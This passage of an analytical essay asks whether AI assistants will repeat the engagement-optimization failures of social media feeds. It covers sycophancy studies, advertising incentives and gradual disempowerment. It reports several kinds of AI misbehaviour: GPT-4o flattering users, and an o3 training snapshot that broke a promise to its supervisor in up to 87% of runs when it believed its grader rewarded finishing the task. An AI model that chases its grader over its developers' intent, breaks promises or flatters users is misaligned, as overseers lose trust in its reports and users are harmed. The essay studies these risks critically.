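Sycophancy has not simply increased as models have improved, although early evidence suggested it would. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites early work by Perez and others, who found that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. Conlon and Schwardmann later sent their participants' opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

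Some recent models rarely fail the older tests. In a small comparison in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures on almost all the standard probes, such as whether they drop a correct answer when the user objects. On a newer test of whether a model challenges the user's account of a personal dispute, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing in half the cases, though the sample of ten prompts is too small to give a precise rate. It is easier to train a model to stand by a fact than to question one side of a personal dispute, because nobody can look up the right answer to the dispute.

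### What developers aim for and what they earn

Both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, say they don't want to build another feed. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI still tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This retention measure has the same weakness for assistants as it does for feeds.

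Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training Claude. Askell and Carlsmith, its lead authors, observe that media optimized for engagement can fail people's long-term interests, and they want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. They accept a user's reliance on Claude if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This comes close to making reflective preference the official target, but it is a statement of intent, and the constitution warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic still has to find out what people would endorse, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its own product seem to be a poor guide.

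Part of OpenAI's argument in its 2025 statement was that subscribers will keep paying for an assistant that helps them. The business has changed since then. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and postponed advertising to focus on improving ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists personalization among the priorities.

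ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By October, it was showing them in 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief said advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday and may not last. Spread over more than a billion weekly users, it comes to at most $3 per user per year.

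Advertising gives OpenAI the same incentive as companies that run feeds to keep people using its product longer. Under a flat fee, each extra message adds to its computing costs but not its revenue. Shirali gives the related example of a therapy chatbot that could keep people talking by validating their feelings, even when this delayed their progress.

But idle hours may be worth less to the company behind an assistant than to the company behind a feed. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. Five minutes with someone about to buy a kitchen may be worth more to an advertiser than an evening of small talk. None of this shows that advertising has changed how OpenAI trains its models, but it gives the company a reason to care about usage that it didn't have when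 it wrote its 2025 statement.

### Which harms a company would notice

In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI repeated the mistake that companies had made when they optimized feeds for clicks. It added a convenient measure of what people liked, and the product got better on that measure but worse for its users. This happened even though the model could follow plain requests and OpenAI's written rules forbade flattery. OpenAI corrected the problem within days, whereas Facebook took two years to learn that its quality terms were helping.

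The speed was largely due to how sudden the change was and how obvious the flattery was. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. If the same change had arrived in 20 small steps over two years, each step might have passed its user trial, and users would have had no clearly different recent version to compare it with.

Some harms also leave the user content. A man who finishes a conversation sure that his brother owes him an apology will probably rate it well and come back, but his brother can't rate it. If the brothers stop speaking, it will happen over months and for several reasons, and the assistant's records won't connect it to the advice.

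Emotional reliance is hard to detect for similar reasons. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Cheng and colleagues' paper has "dependence" in its title, but the researchers measured it by asking people, right after a single exchange, how much they trusted the model and whether they expected to use it again. People could give the same answers about a useful adviser as about one they can no longer do without. In an article from Stanford (2026), Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, which no single conversation could show.

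Averages can hide harm to a minority here too. If an update lowered satisfaction by half a standard deviation for 2 percent of a billion users, it would harm 20 million people, but average satisfaction would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary survey to detect.

A company could look for such harms by keeping a random group of users on a less agreeable version for a year and asking users in both groups, some weeks after they sought advice, how things turned out. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain in either of its two accounts how it would measure that satisfaction.

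## Would a far more capable AI repeat the pattern?

Some critics expect future AI to repeat the failures of feeds on a much larger scale. A single system might run a woman's calendar, choose what she reads, negotiate her salary and tutor her children, while the company that built it judges it by whether she keeps using it. On this view, she would get more and more of what she picks on impulse and less of what she would choose on reflection. Over time, she would have few chances to develop different wants.

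That prediction has five steps:

1. People's behavior differs from what they want on reflection.
2. Optimizing for behavior widens the difference.
3. Developers would still train a far more capable AI on behavior, or on something close to it.
4. Nothing would correct the problem in time.
5. People's values and abilities would then stop developing.

The prediction can be unlikely even if every step is plausible. If each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, a number invented for illustration, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent. The first four steps would still be a serious harm without the fifth. Experiments on feeds provide evidence about whether people's behavior differs from what they want on reflection, and whether optimization widens that gap. They provide much less evidence about what the developers of a different technology will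 reward, and almost none about whether people would stop growing.

### Why the pattern might repeat

Vendrov and Nixon argued in 2019 that work on recommender systems would help people align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Designers of either technology have to build systems that learn a lot from scarce human judgments, interpret wishes expressed in ordinary language, and resist manipulation. Feeds are a harsh test of that resistance because intelligence agencies and marketers attack them constantly. They also have so many users that a bad idea fails quickly. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning feeds would solve 1 to 10 percent of the alignment problem for AGI, though they could imagine the figure being 0.1 percent or 90 percent.

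Shared research problems give the prediction only indirect support, because two technologies can have the same problems and still fail in different ways. Vendrov and Nixon also described how success with feeds could backfire. If recommenders came to seem empathetic and reliable, people might hand more decisions to AI, and the methods that had worked for feeds might not work for more capable systems.

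Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilization without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor and thought. If AI took over the labor and thought, the systems would no longer need people, and votes and purchases would have less influence too.

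They analyze culture as a competition among ideas and habits to spread. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, habits that ruined their followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems create, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea can keep spreading without healthy followers.

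Kulveit and colleagues treat feeds as an early example. They write that recommendation algorithms and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users, have already made content more addictive. They expect more capable systems to find people's weaknesses faster and to produce far stronger temptations than today's social media. They don't measure this trend, and the phone experiment described earlier can't show it because it measured overuse only in 2020.

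But their argument doesn't depend on an exact comparison with feeds. Where a market already rewards something bad for people, they expect AI to pursue that reward more effectively than people do. One example is a feed that earns more when people watch for an extra hour and later regret it.

### What more optimization does

The time limits that people kept in the phone experiment are good evidence that what people do differs from what they want on reflection, but experiments on ranking have found only small average effects on people's satisfaction with what they see.

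Whether optimization widens the gap between what users get and what they could have had depends on which items are available. Suppose each item has some value to the user and some impulsive pull, that the two are unrelated and follow identical bell curves, and that engagement is their sum. If a system picks the most engaging of 100 items, its pick will average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in value, while the most valuable item will average 2.5. With a million items, these averages rise to 3.4 and 4.9. The gap roughly doubles, but the user gets something much better than before.

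The result is different if a few items have enormous pull and no item has similarly extreme value. A wider search then mostly finds the high-pull items, and the value of the pick falls back toward the average.

An AI that writes new material for one person can search a far larger range of material than a feed can. Kulveit and colleagues are in effect betting that this range includes material that is very tempting but has little value. That may be true, but nobody has measured it, and a wider search would also find better tutorials and funnier jokes.

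### An AI that could ask

The main objection to the analogy extends the case for chat assistants. A capable AI could ask the man who watches kitchen accidents why he does it, explain what else he might do with the evening, and predict what he would say about it on Sunday.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, describes a recommender that would do some of this. It would ask users to rate items a few days after seeing them, record which items led to other things they found worthwhile, and occasionally interview them in more depth. Users could steer it with requests such as "I need something light but not mindless", and it would sometimes suggest a walk or a nap instead of another item. Vendrov and Nixon had proposed a simpler version, in which users get a monthly summary of how they spent their time and say how they would ideally have divided it.

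Forethought thinks developers could already build a basic version, but that making it reliable might be hard. Data is a bigger obstacle. People may struggle to judge afterward what was useful to them, and a good system needs a large record of long-term preferences that perhaps only such a system could collect. Forethought suggests using the occasional interviews to calibrate predictions made from data that is easier to collect. This would help with the shortage of answers that weakens survey-based ranking, provided that the people who agree to interviews resemble those who don't.

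More intelligence doesn't remove every obstacle. Many AI systems that infer preferences from choices assume that

chance of choosing an option ∝ e<sup>β × value of the option</sup>

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the man chooses clips over bed 73 percent of the time. This fits a β of 1, with clips worth 2 to him and bed worth 1. It fits a β of −1 equally well, with clips worth −2 and bed worth −1, which describes a man who tends to pick whatever is worse for him. However often he chooses between the two, the record can't show which description is right.

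*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's more general result that even a rule favoring simpler explanations can't rule out that people act to frustrate their own preferences. An AI therefore needs some other source to learn which choices are mistakes. A capable AI would have plenty, including psychology, novels and the people themselves, so the problem is serious for an AI that only watches people but smaller for one that also talks to them.

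Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has another reason to doubt that feeds can teach us much about advanced AI. Shah thinks the core feature of the alignment problem is a system that acts deliberately and plans for situations it hasn't met before, and that recommenders don't do this. This is a good reason to expect few technical lessons from feeds, but it isn't a reason for optimism, because a system that plans can also pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

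Shah also discusses AI that treats what people want as unknown and keeps learning about it. Such an AI would have good reason to be patient. If it had a billion years to improve the world, spending a thousand of them to learn one fact would be worthwhile if that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome.

Shah notes that the weakness of this design is that the AI needs a correct account of how people's behavior relates to what they want. If that account is slightly wrong, the AI could become confident in a slightly wrong goal, with terrible results. Shah is unsure how easily this would happen, since there is a lot of evidence that, for example, people don't want to be murdered. This is less reassuring for the kind of failure seen in feeds, because the evidence about whether people want another hour of video is mixed.

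### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

Even an AI that knew exactly what people would endorse might not act on that knowledge, just as a casino manager can know that a customer wants to go home and still send over a free drink to keep them gambling.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested something similar in language models. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it expects its automated grader to reward behave the same way when the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded one behavior and that the developer's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers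 then checked whether each copy did what the grader was said to reward or what the leadership was said to prefer.

They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and could then break the promise to finish its work.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
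|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leadership prefers finishing | 24% | 9% |

The late snapshot followed the grader in both cases, and the difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The researchers also used 14 coding tests to look at harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation mark the model used, and the grader's supposed taste tended to influence the model more as training went on. When the documents instead described conflicts between users, leadership and an invented European law, the results changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

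The model had information about what its developers wanted and often did something else, which is the important point for the comparison with feeds. If a grader rewarded return visits, a more capable model of this kind could use its understanding of people to keep them coming back. Højmark and colleagues add that more training may not fix the problem, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets the same high score as one that shares the developers' aims.

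The result has limits. The snapshots lacked the safety training OpenAI gives its released models. The promise-breaking figures come from a single task, and the documents may have influenced the model, since they made the early snapshot break its promise less often than before in both conditions. The experiment also tested a conflict between a grader and developers, rather than one between a user's impulses and the user's reflection.

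The low figure of 9 percent also gives developers some hope. A model that follows its grader keeps its promises when it believes the grader rewards honesty, so a better grader should produce better behavior wherever the grader can check the outcome. But it is hard to build a grader that measures what users would endorse. Users' thumbs-up ratings can measure this badly, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed. *Who's in Charge?* found that a scoring model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers still sometimes preferred answers that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs and choices.

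### Feeds and a far more capable AI compared

| | Large feeds today | A far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the system observes | Clicks, viewing time and a few survey answers | Conversations, plans and reasons, perhaps also how things turned out |
| What training rewards | Mostly predicted engagement | Undecided, but could include ratings, finished tasks, written principles or retention |
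| Who pays | Mostly advertisers | Some mix of subscribers, employers, governments and advertisers |
| Power to change people's wants | Small measured effects over weeks or months, with long-run effects unknown | Unknown but probably greater, since it can talk with one person for years |
| User's ability to leave | Easy in practice, but costly if friends stay | Harder if work, services and relationships depend on it |
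| Outside correction | Courts, regulators, rivals and researchers, often years late | The same institutions, which may be slower than the technology and may rely on it |

The strongest reason to expect a far more capable AI to do better than feeds is that it could observe people better. But it could also do worse, because it would have power over what people want and would be hard to leave or correct. Companies and governments can still choose what to reward and who pays.

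In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith, a former recommender engineer, recalls building job recommendations for a site where employers paid to post openings. Employers and job seekers both wanted good matches, so a simple method worked, even though the best outcome was a user who never came back. On a dating app the user pays, but a perfect match ends the subscription, so the company earns more from matches that are almost right. Griffith offers no data on dating apps, and even at the job site the free recommendations cost thousands of dollars a day by drawing people away from a search page that made money. Still, the example shows that charging users doesn't guarantee good service. A company selling an AI could face the same conflict, since an AI that taught customers to do their own taxes would lose their tax business.

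*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) describes how a person's wish changes as it passes through institutions. A wish for connection with friends becomes engagement in the ranking system, daily active users in the company's reports, and quarterly revenue in the stock market. An AI that perfectly carried out the company's intentions would still serve the revenue target. Forethought accepts that advertising gives companies the wrong incentives but doesn't think the problem is insurmountable, because users should on reflection prefer the better system and might pay for it. The newspaper business is some evidence that people will pay for a product they endorse, though many more people read free news.

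### Losing the option to leave

In the two-selves model, a visit's expected value never falls below zero, because a user who expects a loss stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues don't consider a user who can't stay away. The last column below is an inference from their formula and isn't in their paper. It uses the numbers from the earlier table on moreishness, in which the time an item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere.

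| Moreishness | Items in a visit | Value if she can stay away | Value if she has to visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 (stays away) | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 0 (stays away) | −6.5 |
| 0.99 | 104 | 0 (stays away) | −96.5 |

These losses assume that once she has opened the app, she behaves as she did before. If she leaves as soon as she is no longer acting on impulse, she loses less, about 4.6 instead of 6.5 at a moreishness of 0.9. Either way, the loss grows without limit as moreishness approaches one.

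A company that wants long sessions also no longer has a reason to stop at a moreishness of about 0.714, because raising it further always lengthens her visits. Her freedom to stay away therefore protects her even if she never uses it.

She can also lose this protection without anyone forcing her to visit. A visit has a value of zero when it is no better than what she could do instead. If her friends, doctor and employer all move onto the system, her time away from it is worth less. Suppose the value of that time falls from 1 to 0.5 per item. By the formula, a visit to the feed with a moreishness of 0.75, which she used to avoid, is now worth 3.5 to her. She opens it only because her alternatives have become worse. The students who wanted Instagram gone but kept their accounts were in a similar position.

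Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce this kind of dependence. As more of culture and social life passes through AI, people who avoid AI will miss more, and some activities may come to require it, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Dependence isn't always harmful, and people can benefit from relying on a good lawyer. But clients can usually change lawyers, so it matters a great deal whether people can move their records and relationships from one AI to another.

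Shah is willing to accept an AI that people can't switch off. Shah argues that if a toddler in a fit of anger wishes its parents were dead, parents who cared about the toddler wouldn't grant the wish. A commenter replied that such an AI would leave a much smaller margin for error. The calculation above supports the commenter. The parents in Shah's example are right about what the toddler wants, but people need an off switch most when the AI is wrong about what they want.

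### Who would correct it?

Companies that run feeds have been slow to correct harm that was hard to see, and in 2026 courts were still deciding cases about features that had been common for years. Edelman and colleagues argue that democratic decisions and regulation take years or decades while technology changes quickly, so institutions may always be responding to an earlier version of the problem.

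Kulveit and colleagues have a deeper worry, that AI could weaken people's means of correcting such problems. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of its income. Companies and governments have to take people seriously partly because they need people's money, work and taxes. If AI did most of the work, a boycott or strike would matter less, and companies that had grown rich from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Feeds have never posed this problem, because a person who spends three hours a day on TikTok still works, pays taxes and votes.

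*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress slowed for a decade, courts and voters would have time to catch up.

AI could also help people correct this pattern. An independent system could ask thousands of people how some advice had turned out a month after they received it, which no regulator could afford to do by hand. Forethought argues that tools like its proposed recommender would help people make better decisions, including about AI. This works only if the tools are controlled by people who want the correction, and a company with a profitable product may not want it.

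### Would people stop developing?

Studies of feeds have measured activity and what people saw, even in the longest comparisons, which lasted two years at Facebook and about five at Twitter. None followed people from adolescence to middle age to see whether those with one kind of feed became wiser, braver or better at their jobs than those with another. Such a study would take decades, and the technology would change many times before it ended.

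The closest evidence on AI comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe problem, a conversation that could distort the user's view of reality, occurred fewer than once in a thousand conversations. If the risk were the same for everyone, a person with three conversations a day would have about one of these a year at most, but the risk was much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some people repeatedly asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and seem to have sent them with little change. A few later regretted messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

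The same paper distinguishes losing a skill from losing control of one's life. Someone who relies on GPS may never learn to navigate by the stars, but can still go where they want. The loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, judge what is important to them, or act on that judgment. Writing to a person one loves may be such a skill. But the researchers studied single conversations, which can't show whether anyone's abilities declined over time.

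*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a mechanism by which a population's values could stop changing. Language models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and the next models learn from those people. In the paper's mathematical model, this loop can lead a population to settle on false beliefs. The paper also reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. These drops fit the hypothesis, but a change in who used the models, or what they used them for, might also have caused them. A drop in diversity also doesn't mean that values have stopped changing, since people who have more ideas in common can still learn and change their minds together.

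Giving people what they want also wouldn't necessarily make them stagnate, because many people want to learn. An AI that satisfied reflective preferences would help a woman practice the cello, and would let her struggle with a difficult passage if she had asked it to. One of Forethought's other designs is a personal tutor that plans a course around what a person wants to know. People would be more likely to stop developing if the AI served their momentary wants, or if it learned their considered wants once and then kept those wants from changing.

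### Preferences as the wrong target

An AI that spent the rest of a person's life serving what she wanted on reflection at 20 would be an odd kind of success, since even her considered wants may change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like this that AI shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all, whether revealed, stated or reflective.

In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and sometimes have no ranking to report. A woman choosing between a career in medicine and one in music may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either. Preferences also drift over time, and they change when people learn new facts, adapt to bad circumstances, or deliberately take up a new way of life.

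A common proposal is to satisfy the preferences a person would have with better information. This handles changes in preference that come from learning, but not other changes. A man who gives up banking to become a monk may have learned nothing new about either life, so more information wouldn't show whether an AI should serve the banker's preferences or the monk's. Serving whatever he wants now would bring back the incentive to change what he wants.

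Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI to the standards of its role, as people do with doctors and teachers. For a general assistant, this means admitting uncertainty about what a person wants and leaving hard choices to that person. It also means letting the person's values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulation, and respecting other people's interests. They argue that much current training already works like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is truthful or helpful rather than whether they like it. Users' thumbs-up ratings are closer to a record of what people like.

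Edelman and colleagues agree that preferences leave out too much, and want AI systems to represent why people value things. When someone asks for help with their health, for example, an AI should find out whether they mean living as long as possible or feeling energetic and happy. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

Feeds treat what someone watches at midnight as an instruction. An assistant judged by standards like a good teacher's, instead of by engagement, would avoid that mistake, just as a good teacher doesn't treat a pupil's boredom in one lesson as proof that the lesson was bad. It would also have a reason to care whether the person was growing, even if they never asked for that.

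But somebody has to decide what the role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, and companies with a financial interest would try to influence the negotiation. Developers would then have to train the AI to meet the standards, and a model could learn to satisfy the grader instead, as the late o3 snapshot did. Developers would also have to check whether the assistant helped people develop, by looking at what people did and asking them what they thought. Both methods have already proved difficult with feeds.
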